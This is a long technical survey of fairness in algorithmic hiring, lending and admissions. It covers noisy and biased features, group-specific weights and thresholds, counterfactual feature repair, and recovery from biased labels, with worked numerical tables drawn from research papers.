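Reich (2021) explains in *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* that Aigner and Cain's employer treats people with equal expected ability equally but people with equal true ability unequally, as the 79% and 61% chances in the table illustrate. In a dispute about statistical discrimination, the employer can therefore truthfully claim that it applied the same standard of expected skill to everyone, and a highly skilled applicant from B can truthfully reply that an equally skilled applicant from A had a better chance.

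*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studies an employer that selects the applicants with the highest estimates, either because it does not know that one group's estimates are noisier or because it refuses to use group membership. Estimates can be noisier for one group because evaluators have less experience with it. For instance, only one of France's 40 largest listed companies had a woman as chief executive between 2016 and 2020, so people who hire top executives have had little practice judging women for these jobs.

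Emelianov and colleagues assume that true quality has the same normal distribution in both groups and that estimates of it are right on average. If the employer selects fewer than half of all applicants, it takes a larger share of the group with noisier estimates, because noise produces more very high estimates. If it selects more than half, it takes a smaller share of that group. They prove that requiring equal selection rates raises the average quality of those selected, except when exactly half are selected and the rates are already equal. The best rule goes further and, when places are scarce, selects a smaller share of the noisier group than of the other.

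The grades-only example shows the size of these effects. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants and there are about 210 places.

| Rule | Cut-off for A | Cut-off for B | Selected from A | Selected from B | Average true skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off on grades | 1.58 | 1.58 | 79 | 132 | 1.34 |
| Equal selection rates | 1.40 | 1.77 | 105 | 105 | 1.39 |
| Equal predicted skill | 1.25 | 2.00 | 132 | 79 | 1.40 |

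Equal selection rates, known as demographic parity, achieve about three-quarters of the possible improvement, and the employer does not need to know how noisy either group's grades are. People usually think this rule sacrifices quality.

However, if an employer already uses the correct weights for each group, imposing equal rates lowers the average quality of its selection. In a two-stage process, where an interview reveals true quality, equal rates at the first stage help if the employer interviews only slightly more people than it can hire, or a large share of all applicants. Between these two cases, equal rates can do harm, though Emelianov and colleagues found that the harm was much smaller than the gain in the other cases. They do not claim that their result covers estimates that are both noisy and biased, as B's grades are before the employer adds back the 0.5.

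Noisier information can also affect who gets an interview. Escudé and colleagues show that if interviews are costly, firms are less willing to interview people from a group whose interviews reveal less. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026) finds the opposite when applicants can behave strategically. In its model, an employer choosing which group to invite prefers the noisier group because its members have less reason to game the process, even though that group has a lower approval rate.

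### Fit the best predictor, then choose the threshold

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a preference for fairness should not change how an institution makes its predictions. In their view, it should use every feature that improves accuracy, including group membership, and pursue equity only through its thresholds. An employer that cares about equity should therefore still correct its feature weights, even if the correct weights reduce the number of people selected from a wronged group.

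In the running example, an employer that wants to select 17.0% of B could keep A's weights, and the people it selected would have an average true skill of 1.21. If it instead used B's weights and lowered the cut-off to 0.83, it would select the same number of people from B, but their average true skill would be 1.29. Because B's weights rank people in B more accurately, the employer can meet any target for B with a smaller loss of skill.

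In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) modeled a planner who values both good outcomes and a fairer distribution of them. They proved that the planner's preference for equity does not change how she trains the algorithm, as long as she makes the decisions herself. If private firms make the decisions and some want to discriminate, the result holds only if the firms must disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule.

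The 2018 paper tested the idea on college admissions, and Kleinberg and colleagues give the details in their 2019 article on discrimination law. The data come from a survey that followed American students from eighth grade in 1988 until 2000. The sample contains 4,274 white and 469 black students who had attended a four-year college. The models used high school test scores, course grades, subjects taken and extracurricular activities to predict whether a student's college grade average would fall below 2.75. About 18% of the white students and 31% of the black students had averages below 2.75.

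The study compared three models: one that did not use race, one that adjusted the features so that black and white students had the same average on each, and one that used race in its predictions. It then simulated a college that admits half of the students. For each model, it ranked black and white applicants separately and admitted black applicants from the top of their list until they made up a chosen share of the class.

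When 14% of the admitted class ended up below 2.75, black students made up 7% of the class under the race-blind model, 11% under the model with adjusted features and 19% under the race-aware model, compared with 10% of the whole sample. Adjusting the averages resembles adding 0.5 back to everyone's grades in B. It changes the level of a feature but not how informative it is, whereas the race-aware model could account for both.

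The 19% figure should be read with care. Half of the sample is about 2,370 students, so if the simulation counted each student once, a 19% share would mean admitting about 450 of the 469 black students, and the college would hardly need to rank them.

The rankings provide better evidence for using different weights. The race-blind model ranked some black students near the top for risk, while the race-aware model correctly placed them in the lowest-risk tenth. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, the rankings differed because test scores and other features related differently to college success for black and white students. The race-blind model therefore rejected some strong black applicants and admitted weaker ones in their place, and a lower threshold would not have corrected that error.

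The conclusion depends on college grades being a sound measure of success. Kleinberg and colleagues' clearest hypothetical case is a firm that predicts future sales from past sales and managers' ratings. The managers rate men sensibly but give every woman the lowest possible rating. An algorithm that cannot use gender treats the ratings as equally meaningful for everyone and underrates the women. An algorithm that can use gender learns that the ratings predict sales for men but not for women, so it gives women's ratings no weight. This correction is possible only because sales are measured independently of the managers' ratings.

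Without such a check, training can make the problem worse. Suppose the biased instructors graded both the coursework used as the model's input and the later courses whose grades it predicts. Students who lost points in one would tend to lose them in the other, so B's grades would appear highly predictive and the trainer would give them more weight. Rambachan and colleagues maintain that their result holds even when the outcome is mismeasured, because a planner who suspects bias can adjust the threshold for the disadvantaged group. But that works only if the biased outcome still ranks the group's members correctly. Otherwise, the planner also needs to know whose outcomes are wrong.

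### Separate models and small samples

Where the law allows it, an employer can get different weights for A and B by training a separate model on each group. A single linear model can also weight features differently by group if it includes group membership and interaction terms, which multiply group membership by each of the other features. Without the interaction terms, group membership only adds the same amount to every score in B, and the two groups still share the weights on grades and the test. Some flexible learning algorithms, such as those based on decision trees, can learn these differences without explicit interaction terms.

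Fitting a separate model to each group leaves each model with fewer people to learn from. When an employer estimates weights from a small sample, it mistakes some of the chance patterns in that sample for real ones. This error grows with the number of weights and shrinks with the number of records. Using A's weights for B avoids this error, but those weights are systematically wrong for B.

In the running example, using A's weights in B adds 0.138 to the average squared error of the predictions. Suppose the employer has performance ratings for past employees from B, and each rating equals true skill plus noise with a variance of 1. With two features, the employer needs about 31 records before weights estimated from B alone are better on average than A's. With fifty features that together predict skill no better than those two, it needs about 515. These rough figures come from the standard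 formula for fitting a linear model to normally distributed data, and they assume that the records are a fair sample of B's applicants.

By that measure, the 469 black students in the admissions data would be enough to fit a separate model with a few features, but perhaps not one with fifty. A common compromise is to train one model on everyone and let B's weights differ from A's only where B's data provide strong evidence of a difference. If B is small, most of its weights stay close to A's.

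*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates the part of a disparity that comes from the choice of model from the part that comes from the data. It estimates the highest accuracy that any model could achieve on given data while meeting a fairness criterion, and compares real models with that limit. If a model cannot represent the pattern in B, the institution needs a different model rather than more records from B. If B's records lack important features, the institution needs to collect the missing information, because a more complicated model will not help.

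In experiments on standard datasets, the best existing fairness methods came close to the limit. When one group had more missing values than the other, the limit worsened and the methods became much less effective. The running example has the same structure. Switching from A's weights to B's corrects the model and raises the correlation in B from 0.816 to 0.866, the highest possible with these two features.

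### Collecting more information about one group

An employer can go beyond that limit by learning more about applicants from B. Suppose it gives them a second work-sample test that is as precise as the first and independent of it. The precisions in B then total 6, and the best score is (g + 2t₁ + 2t₂) / 6, where t₁ and t₂ are the two test results. Its correlation with true skill rises from 0.866 to 0.913. At a cut-off of 1.0, the employer selects 13.7% of B instead of 12.4%, and an applicant from B with a true skill of 1.5 has a 75% chance of selection instead of 61%. Dropping the only test would instead lower the correlation to 0.894 in A and 0.707 in B. This kind of loss is one worry about colleges that stop using admissions tests.

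Reich calls the strategy of collecting more data on a disadvantaged group "affirmative information". Her argument starts from a different problem, in which the groups' average ability really does differ, perhaps because one group attended worse schools. Even if the data are equally informative about both groups, uncertainty pulls each person's prediction towards the average of their own group. With normal distributions, the expected prediction for someone with true ability a is

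(1 − γ) × group average + γ × a

where γ is the share of the variation in ability that the data explain. Suppose γ is 0.75 and the group averages are 0 and −1. Someone with a true ability of 1 can then expect a prediction of 0.75 in the first group but only 0.50 in the second. Removing group membership from the data does not solve the problem if other features, such as income, explain the difference between the groups.

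Reich proved that an institution has only two ways to give qualified people from the lower-average group at least the same chance of selection as qualified people from the other group. It can select enough people from the lower-average group, for example by lowering that group's cut-off, that the group makes up a larger share of those selected than of those who are qualified. Otherwise, its decisions about that group must be more accurate than its decisions about the other group, both for the people it selects and for those it rejects.

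Reich compared the two approaches in a simulation of lending, using a US Census Bureau survey. A borrower counted as creditworthy if they paid their rent or mortgage and utility bills in every month of 2014. A basic model that used only assets, debt and income approved a smaller share of the creditworthy people with no education beyond high school than of those with more education. Reich then simulated a lender that set separate cut-offs to equalize those shares, and another that kept one standard but used much richer data about the less-educated applicants, including their detailed finances, family structure and access to food.

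Separate cut-offs equalized the approval rates of creditworthy people in the two groups. The rate rose for less-educated applicants and fell for the others, because the lender tightened its standards for the others to protect its profit. Richer data raised the rate for less-educated applicants further in most cases and barely changed it for the others. It also increased the lender's profit, before counting the cost of the data.

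Much of this advantage comes from how the lender responds. *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021), an earlier version that predicted payments in 2016, also compared the approaches before the lender had adjusted its cut-offs. In that comparison, richer data raised the approval rate of creditworthy less-educated applicants at many cut-offs, but by less than separate cut-offs did. Richer data improved prediction modestly, reducing the average squared error for this group from 0.098 to 0.092.

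Reich notes that the data cost money and help less when the cut-off is low, because a more accurate model spreads scores out and pushes more people below a low cut-off. Her simulated lender also asked less-educated applicants for sensitive details that it did not need from anyone else, and it had to know which applicants were in the group to score them with a separate model. Affirmative information therefore avoids a lower cut-off but still treats the groups differently.

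More information can also hurt a group that employers overrate. *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2025) gives a model in which highly productive workers produce 1, the rest produce 0, and employers pay what they expect each person to produce. Suppose half of a group is highly productive but employers believe that only 40% are. Everyone earns 0.4 when employers have no information about individuals, and average pay rises to 0.5 when they have perfect information. If employers had believed that 60% were highly productive, the same information would have lowered average pay from 0.6 to 0.5. In this model, more information never lowers the average pay of a group that employers underrate or judge correctly, as long as more skilled workers are better at every task. More information about two groups can still widen the pay gap between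 them.

New information must also affect the decision. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) assume that employers combine a subjective impression, which is noisier for minority applicants, with verifiable facts, which are equally precise for everyone. If so, the gap between minority and other applicants should be larger in jobs where screening relies more on impressions. To test this, the researchers sent 36,880 fictitious applications from new graduates to 9,220 job advertisements in 2016 and 2017, with names and credentials assigned at random.

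Braun and colleagues found that two easily verified credentials, a sales internship and combined programming and data-analysis skills, raised callbacks overall. In jobs with structured screening, they also narrowed the gap between white men and other applicants by 4.1 and 3.7 percentage points, enough to close a gap of about 2 points, although the estimates are imprecise. In jobs that relied more on judgment, the same credentials did not narrow the gap. The type of job was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the jobs could explain this result. But it fits the researchers' model, in which a verifiable fact narrows the gap only if employers give it enough weight relative to their own impression of the applicant.

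## Can a distorted feature be corrected before the model uses it?

An employer that knows which instructors marked students down can correct the affected grades and leave the feature weights alone. This correction, called feature repair, can achieve more than a new cut-off or new weights, but the employer has to know more about how the grades were distorted.

### Adding the lost points back

If instructors took 0.5 off the grades of everyone in B, an employer that adds 0.5 back selects the same people as one that lowers B's cut-off from 1.0 to 0.714. Adding the 0.5 back also makes the scores comparable, which helps if a human reviewer sees them.

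The two remedies match because the score in the running example is a weighted sum. In other models, even a uniform penalty can change the order of applicants. Suppose a college multiplies each applicant's grade average by the difficulty of their courses. One applicant from B deserves a grade average of 3.0 in courses of difficulty 1.0, for a score of 3.0. Another deserves a grade average of 2.1 in courses of difficulty 1.5, for a score of 3.15. If instructors take 0.5 off both grade averages, the scores become 2.5 and 2.4. Adding 0.5 back to each grade average restores the order, which no cut-off on the final score can do.

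Repair helps most when the penalty varies and the employer knows who received it. In the earlier example, a quarter of B's students lost 2 points and the rest lost nothing. Suppose also that half of B attended a school where every second student lost 2 points, and the other half attended a school where nobody did. The more the employer knows, the better it can rank applicants from B:

| What the employer knows | Points it adds back | Feature weights | Correlation with true skill in B |
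|---|---|---|---|
| Average penalty in B | 0.5 for everyone | A's | 0.816 |
| Average and spread of penalties in B | 0.5 for everyone | B's own | 0.866 |
| Average and spread at each school | 1 at the first school, 0 at the second | Separate for each school | 0.893 |
| Each student's penalty | 2 or 0 | A's | 0.926 |

With the full repair, B's grades are as informative as A's, so applicants from B have the same chance of selection as equally skilled applicants from A.

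An employer that misjudges the size of the penalty can select far too few or far too many people from B. If everyone in B lost 0.5, the employer should select 14.0% of B, but it selects about 8% if it adds nothing back and 22% if it adds back 1.0.

An employer with sound records of later performance may not have to calculate the penalty separately. A linear model that includes group membership estimates the average penalty in B, and one that also includes the instructor can estimate each instructor's penalty if it has data on enough students. Correcting the feature explicitly matters more when the outcomes are missing or also biased, but then the size of the penalty has to come from another source.

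### Inferring what the grades would have been

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose a more general method that starts from a causal model. This is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with equations that describe those effects. In the running example, arrows run from skill to grades, from group to grades, and from skill to later job performance. If B's penalty is uniform, the equation for grades is:

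g = q − 0.5 × b + noise

where b is 1 for students in B and 0 for students in A. For a student from B with recorded grades of 1.0, the method has three steps:

1. Infer the hidden causes from the record. Skill plus noise must equal 1.5.
2. Change the student's group to A and leave skill and noise as they are.
3. Recompute the grades, which become 1.5.

With a uniform penalty, this is the same as adding 0.5 back. The method is more useful when group membership affects several features in different ways.

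Kusner and colleagues call a prediction counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Write Ŷ(A) and Ŷ(B) for the predictions that one person would receive as a member of A and of B. Because the hidden causes may be uncertain, the definition compares probabilities:

P(Ŷ(A) = y | features, group) = P(Ŷ(B) = y | features, group) for every y

The simplest way to meet this condition is to predict only from variables that group membership does not affect. This means using the inferred sum of skill and noise instead of recorded grades.

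Leaving group membership out of the model can violate the condition. In one of the paper's examples, aggressive drivers and people of a certain race both prefer red cars, but people of that race are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour alone overcharges members of that race. A linear model that uses both colour and race can separate the two reasons for owning a red car, and its predictions are counterfactually fair.

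Kusner and colleagues tested the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted first-year grades from college grades and scores on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They believed that race and sex had biased all three measures, so they could not use any of them directly.

Their first fair model assumes a hidden variable, knowledge, which affects all three measures and has the same distribution in every group. It estimates each student's knowledge from the record and predicts from that estimate alone. Their second model predicts college grades and LSAT scores from race and sex, then keeps only the difference between each student's actual and predicted results. If a student's grades are 0.3 above the prediction for their race and sex, the final model uses +0.3 for grades, whatever that prediction was.

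The root mean squared error, a measure of typical prediction error, was 0.873 for an ordinary model that used every feature, including race and sex. It was 0.894 for the model without race and sex, 0.918 for the fair model based on differences and 0.929 for the fair model based on knowledge. The fair models' errors were 5% to 6% larger than the ordinary model's. But the errors measure how well each model predicts first-year grades, which Kusner and colleagues consider biased, so they do not show that the fair models estimate ability less accurately.

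To check for counterfactual fairness, the researchers generated students from the knowledge model, changed their race or sex, and compared the predictions. The ordinary model's predictions shifted with race but hardly at all with sex. This check assumes the knowledge model is right, so it cannot test that assumption.

The method relies on the strong assumption that knowledge has the same distribution in every group. If poorer schools taught some students less, the method treats the real gap in knowledge as bias and removes it. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the criterion adds little beyond requiring equal selection rates. Ricardo Silva, one of Kusner's co-authors, disputes this in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024).

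A selection rule can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. For example, an employer that takes the best 14% of A and draws 14% of B by lottery satisfies demographic parity, but a strong applicant from B would have had a better chance as a member of A. In simple causal models like the one for grades, however, counterfactual fairness implies equal selection rates. An institution that wants to remove the instructors' bias but keep real differences in preparation can limit the correction to particular arrows in the causal diagram.

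### Correcting test scores

*Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions* (Wang, Sridhar and Blei, 2019) simulates a university with records of 5,000 past applicants. Its admissions committee favours men over women with the same test score. Women also score about 2 points lower out of 100, because they have less access to test preparation.

The method first trains a model to imitate the committee, then makes two adjustments. To remove the committee's preference, it averages the model's predictions for a man and a woman with the same score. Wang and colleagues call the result "equal opportunities", which differs from the equal opportunity criterion defined earlier. To correct the scores, the method works out what each applicant would have scored as a man and as a woman:

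score as a member of a sex = average for that sex + (actual score − average for the applicant's own sex)

It then averages the predictions for these two scores. After the first adjustment, a man and a woman who both scored 85 each have a 77% chance of admission. After the second, the woman's chance is 78% and the man's is 76%. The changes are small because the simulated gap in preparation was worth only 2 points.

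This correction shifts every woman's score by the same amount, so the order among women stays the same. If the test is the only feature, a lower cut-off for women would work equally well. The correction can do more than a lower cut-off if an institution has several features and wants to correct only some of them, for example test scores but not interests.

On census data about who earns more than $50,000, an ordinary model was 78.6% accurate, Wang and colleagues' corrected model was 77.1% accurate, and Kusner's method was 75.1% accurate. Wang and colleagues attribute their advantage over Kusner's method to using all the features. The census test measures accuracy against recorded incomes, while the admissions simulation measures it against the decisions of a biased committee. Wang and colleagues suggest predicting first-year grades instead where a university has them.

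### Separate descriptions for two kinds of bias

Users of ProbLog4Fairness, a method by Adriaensen and colleagues, describe the suspected bias as a short program of rules, each of which holds with a stated probability. One template covers measurement bias, in which a feature misstates a quality but the outcome depends on its true value. Another approach covers historical bias, in which discrimination changed people's real circumstances and, through them, their outcomes.

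To correct measurement bias, the user states how often the recorded feature is wrong in each group. Suppose a woman's file shows an unstable work history, but there is a 30% chance that her history was stable and the record reflects maternity leave. If the model gives applicants with stable histories an 80% chance of doing well and the others a 40% chance, her prediction is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52%. If records of stable histories are always right, the difference between a stable and an unstable record shrinks from 40 points to 28 for women. The correction therefore acts like a smaller feature weight, and it cannot identify which women have misleading records.

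Under historical bias, the recorded features are accurate. For example, discrimination may have lowered people's incomes, which makes them more likely to default on loans. A model trained on these records can still learn the right link between income and repayment, as long as that link would be the same without discrimination. The method then corrects income only when it makes a prediction, to estimate how likely the person would have been to repay without discrimination. A bank that lends on this basis should expect more defaults than predicted.

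Adriaensen and colleagues tested both approaches on synthetic datasets of 10,000 people. When given the correct bias probabilities, ProbLog4Fairness was about as accurate on unbiased data as a model trained on unbiased data. Other methods, including group-specific thresholds, generally achieved equal selection rates but were less accurate.

These tests give only limited support for feature repair in hiring. The paper's experiments on real data, which used student records and celebrity photographs, involved biased labels, not biased features. In the synthetic test of measurement bias, the model learned from distorted features but predicted from correct ones. An employer would have only distorted features for new applicants, and only the test of historical bias reproduced that situation.

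In a test with biased labels, small errors in the bias probabilities that the user supplies did little harm. Adriaensen and colleagues calculate that estimating one such probability to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 184 cases in which both the true and the recorded values are known. In the work-history example, an employer would have to check the real histories of 184 women.

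### Simulated college admissions

Joachim Baumann and four co-authors simulated both kinds of bias in work included in his thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*. Their imaginary college relies heavily on the SAT, an American admissions test, and one group scores lower. In one version, past disadvantage has lowered the group's real skills, and the SAT measures them correctly. In the other, the groups have equal skills, but the SAT understates those of the lower-scoring group.

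Each simulation had 100,000 applicants, half of them in the disadvantaged group. The researchers trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on two-thirds of the applicants and tested it on the rest. They increased the gap in scores from zero to more than twice the standard deviation of the underlying skill. With no bias, the model was 86% accurate and accepted 43% of each group.

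When past disadvantage had lowered real skills, hiding group membership from the model changed nothing, because the scores already contained the difference. Group-specific thresholds could satisfy the criterion they targeted, but they made other fairness measures worse. No method removed all the historical bias. Thresholds that equalized selection rates reduced accuracy considerably as the bias grew, while thresholds for other criteria did not. When the bias affected a less important feature, equalizing selection rates reduced accuracy only slightly.

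The researchers did not try to repair the scores, but the effect of doing so follows from their equations. Adding back the lost points would give both groups the same distribution of scores and keep the order within each group. For the same number of places, the college would therefore admit essentially the same people as under equal selection rates, and lose the same accuracy. Accuracy falls because the simulation measures it by outcomes that past disadvantage actually worsened.

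When the SAT understated skills, a model given group membership lost a little accuracy but did not become less fair. In effect, it learned to add the missing points back. A model without group membership was less accurate and was unfair on every measure the researchers considered.

### What a repair has to assume

The two versions of the simulation produce similar-looking data but need different remedies. *Can Fairness be Automated?* (2023) likewise notes that unequal base rates can be a sign of either historical or measurement bias, and that addressing measurement bias requires careful study of how the data were produced.

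Suppose an employer sees only grades, and B's average is 0.5 below A's. Instructors may have taken 0.5 off everyone in B, or B's schools may have taught less, leaving B's average skill 0.5 lower. The grades are the same in both cases. But an applicant from B with recorded grades of 1.0 has a predicted skill of 1.2 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, so with a cut-off of 1.0 the employer would select them only in the first. A work-sample test could help to tell the cases apart, provided the test isn't biased in the same way.

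Kusner and colleagues concede that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, and that even experiments on every variable could not settle which set is right, because nobody can observe the same student as a member of both groups. They recommend treating a causal model as a conjecture and revising it when new data contradict it. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) applies a different counterfactual test to the law school data and finds that the choice of test can affect which model to use.

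Some critics also deny that race and sex can be causes. Kusner and colleagues reply that these words stand for many narrower causes, some of which researchers can change, for example by randomizing the names on job applications.

Even a correct causal model cannot recover information lost from the record. If nobody can find out which students in B lost 2 points, a repair based on linear scores does no better than using separate weights for B.

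Defenders of the causal approach answer that other methods rely on similar assumptions without stating them. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires group membership to have no average effect on decisions. An institution could follow this rule and still discriminate strongly against half of a group and strongly in favour of the other half. Anyone who denies that this is happening is making a claim about how individuals would have fared in another group, which is the kind of claim the rule was meant to avoid.

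The same reply applies to thresholds and feature weights. Lowering B's cut-off to undo a penalty assumes that the penalty did not change the ranking within B, and giving B's grades less weight assumes that they are less informative about skill. But these remedies need less detail than a full repair, which requires knowing each student's penalty.

If several causal models are plausible, Kusner and colleagues suggest looking for predictions that are approximately fair under all of them. An employer can also check how many decisions depend on which model is used. In the grades-only example, with a cut-off of 1.0 on predicted skill, applicants in B need a recorded grade of 0.75 if instructors marked them down, and 1.375 if their schools taught them less. About 8.5% of applicants in B have grades between these two figures, and the choice of model changes the decision only for them.

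## What if the training labels or the training sample are biased?

Separate feature weights help only if the employer has a sound record of performance to train on. If managers rated past employees unfairly, a model that fits the ratings better also reproduces the managers' prejudice more accurately.

Suppose grades and the work-sample test are as informative in B as in A. Half the people in B work part-time, which in this example has nothing to do with skill, and managers rate them 1 point too low. Every rating also contains random noise with a variance of 1. The employer trains two models for B on these ratings:

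| Features in the model for B | Correlation with ratings | Correlation with true skill |
|---|---|---|
| Grades and test | 0.617 | 0.926 |
| Grades, test and part-time work | 0.701 | 0.815 |

An employer that sees only the ratings would choose the second model, which takes 1 point off every part-time applicant's score. If it then selects 140 of 1,000 applicants from B, it takes 121 full-time and 19 part-time workers, when it should take 70 of each. No cut-off for B can correct that ranking. The first model takes 0.5 off every score in B, which a lower cut-off for B can undo. Deleting the part-time feature would therefore help here, but a longer application form usually contains other signs of part-time work.

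### Changing the label

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues documented a harmful choice of label in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). US health systems used the algorithm to find the patients with the greatest health needs for extra-care programmes, but it predicted medical costs instead. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, yet Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

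The researchers changed the training label from cost to illness, which increased Black patients' share of the people with the highest scores. A lower cut-off for Black patients would also have admitted more of them, but it would have prioritized those on whom the health system already spent the most.

Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* that a fairness criterion can hide this kind of error. If a hospital trains a model on costs and imposes equalized odds, the fairness test also uses cost to measure need. The minority patients it selects may still be sicker than the majority patients it selects, even though the test shows no unfairness.

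An employer can change the label only if it has a fairer measure of performance than its supervisors' ratings. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) makes the general point that existing remedies for label bias need either the true labels or knowledge of the bias, but label bias mostly arises where true labels are expensive or impossible to get.

### Good performers who are missing or recorded as poor

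An employer without better labels can still make progress if it knows what kind of bias it faces. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study a model in which there is a best possible selection rule for each group. The best rule selects the same share of A and B. It is wrong about a share η of the people in each group, and its errors are random. The records for A are sound, but two things happen to the records for B:

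1. The file keeps a share k₁ of B's good performers and a share k₀ of its poor performers.
2. Managers record a share v of the remaining good performers as poor. (The earlier formula for label bias called this share u.)

Either step can make ordinary training fail. Suppose the best rule would select 300 people from B, of whom 200 would do well and 100 would not. If the training file keeps all the poor performers but only a third of the good ones, it contains about 67 successes and 100 failures. A model that makes as few errors as possible on this file rejects all 300.

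Blum and Stangl asked which remedies let the trainer recover the best rule, given enough data. The trainer has only the biased data, so any fairness check must use that data too.

| Remedy during training | Good performers missing | Good performers recorded as poor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Works | Works | Works |
| Equalized odds | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Sample weights for B | Works | Works | Can fail |

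Equal opportunity works because both steps affect B's good performers at random. Those still recorded as good are therefore a random sample of all good performers in B, so the best rule selects the same share of them as before and still meets the criterion. The criterion also prevents the mistake in the last example. A model that rejects everyone in B would have to reject everyone in A too, and A's accurate records show how many good performers that would lose.

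This protection depends on A being large enough and the outcomes being predictable enough. If r is B's share of the population, equal opportunity recovers the best rule when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)k₁(1 − 2v) − ηk₀] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)k₀ − ηk₁(1 − 2v)] > 0

Rejecting everyone produces the fewest errors on the file if the first condition fails, and accepting everyone does if the second fails. In this model, both conditions hold for any amount of bias if B is at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong about fewer than a quarter of people.

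Equalized odds fails when managers record good performers from group B as poor. The best rule then seems to select too many poor performers from B, as in the earlier example of 200 applicants.

Demographic parity can still work when only the labels are biased, although Blum and Stangl leave it out of their table because they think it fails in every column. Biased labels don't change the mix of applicants from B, so the best rule still selects equal shares of A and B. For this case, the conditions for demographic parity in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) reduce to those for equal opportunity. Demographic parity does fail when good performers are missing, because the training data then has the wrong mix of applicants from B.

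### Deriving the sample weight

If the only problem is that the file omits some of B's good performers, weighting those who remain by 1/k₁ restores the balance. If managers recorded good performers as poor, the calculation takes one more step.

Let p be the share of A that performs well. Blum and Stangl assume equal base rates, so p is also the true share in B. The file lists a share p(1 − v) of B as good and the remaining 1 − p(1 − v) as poor. A sample weight Z on each recorded good performer in B should make the odds of a good record the same as in A:

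Z × p(1 − v) / (1 − p(1 − v)) = p / (1 − p)

Solving for Z gives

Z = (1 − p(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − p))

If p and v are both 0.5, then Z = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The employer can estimate v from its own records. If half of A but only a quarter of B have good records, it can infer that managers misrecorded half of B's good performers, provided the base rates are equal.

The next table applies this sample weight to 1,000 people from B. The best rule selects half of them and is wrong about 20%.

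| | Best rule selects: good | Best rule selects: poor | Best rule rejects: good | Best rule rejects: poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| File | 200 | 300 | 50 | 450 |
| File with Z = 3 | 600 | 300 | 150 | 450 |

In the unweighted file, poor records outnumber good ones in both halves, so ordinary training rejects everyone. With Z = 3, good records outnumber poor ones among the people the best rule selects, and training recovers that rule.

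The probabilities are still wrong. People whom the best rule selects have a true chance of 80%, but their chance in the weighted file is 67%, so an employer that required 70% would reject all of them. The sample weight corrects only the decision at a 50% cut-off, and it works like a group-specific threshold. In the unweighted file, the two halves have recorded chances of 40% and 10%. Multiplying the odds by 3 has the same effect as lowering B's cut-off from 50% to 25%.

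### Where sample weights fail and equal opportunity works

Two biases can cancel out in a group's overall share of good performers and still mislead the trainer. In Blum and Stangl's counterexample, the best rule makes no errors and a quarter of each group performs well. Suppose group B has 1,200 people, 300 of them good performers. The training data include all 300 but only 300 of the 900 poor performers, and managers record half of the good performers as poor. The data then list 150 people as good and 450 as poor, so the recorded share of good performers is still a quarter.

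That is 25% good, the same as in A, so Z = 1 and the sample weights change nothing. But the 300 people whom the best rule would select now have 150 good records and 150 poor ones, so training does not favor selecting them over rejecting them.

With slightly more bias, the trainer makes the wrong choice. If managers record 60% of the good performers as poor, the file lists 120 people as good and 480 as poor. Matching A's odds gives a sample weight of 4/3, which makes the 120 good records count as 160. That is still fewer than the 180 good performers listed as poor, so the trainer rejects everyone in B.

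Equal opportunity prevents this. Suppose A also has 1,200 people. On the file, the best rule seems to make 180 errors in B and makes none in A. Rejecting everyone in B would reduce the errors there to 120, but to satisfy equal opportunity, the employer would also have to reject everyone in A and lose 300 good performers.

### How far the theorem reaches

Blum and Stangl assume that the groups have equal base rates and that the best rule has the same error rate in each. The second assumption fails if one group's features are less informative. Suppose half of group A and half of group B perform well, and the best rule selects half of each group. Because B's grades are noisier, the rule is wrong about 30% of B but only 10% of A. It selects 90% of the good performers in A and 70% of those in B. This rule violates equal opportunity even on perfect records, so training that enforces equal opportunity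 cannot recover it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to impose equal opportunity on a group that needs different feature weights.

Sharma and Deshpande explain why the theorem works and extend it. If x is the true chance that someone in B performs well, the chance on file is

(1 − v)x / (x + (k₀/k₁)(1 − x))

This always rises with x, so the bias doesn't change the ranking within B. Training under equal opportunity then amounts to choosing a threshold for each group. The theorem, like Favier and colleagues' formulas for label and selection bias, covers only distortions that a different threshold can undo.

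Their extension requires equal base rates but lets the best rule's error rate vary from person to person, as long as it stays below a limit that is less than one half. They say the same proof allows a different limit for each group. But the 10% and 30% example has equal base rates and still violates equal opportunity, so the extension also requires the best rule to select the same share of good performers in each group.

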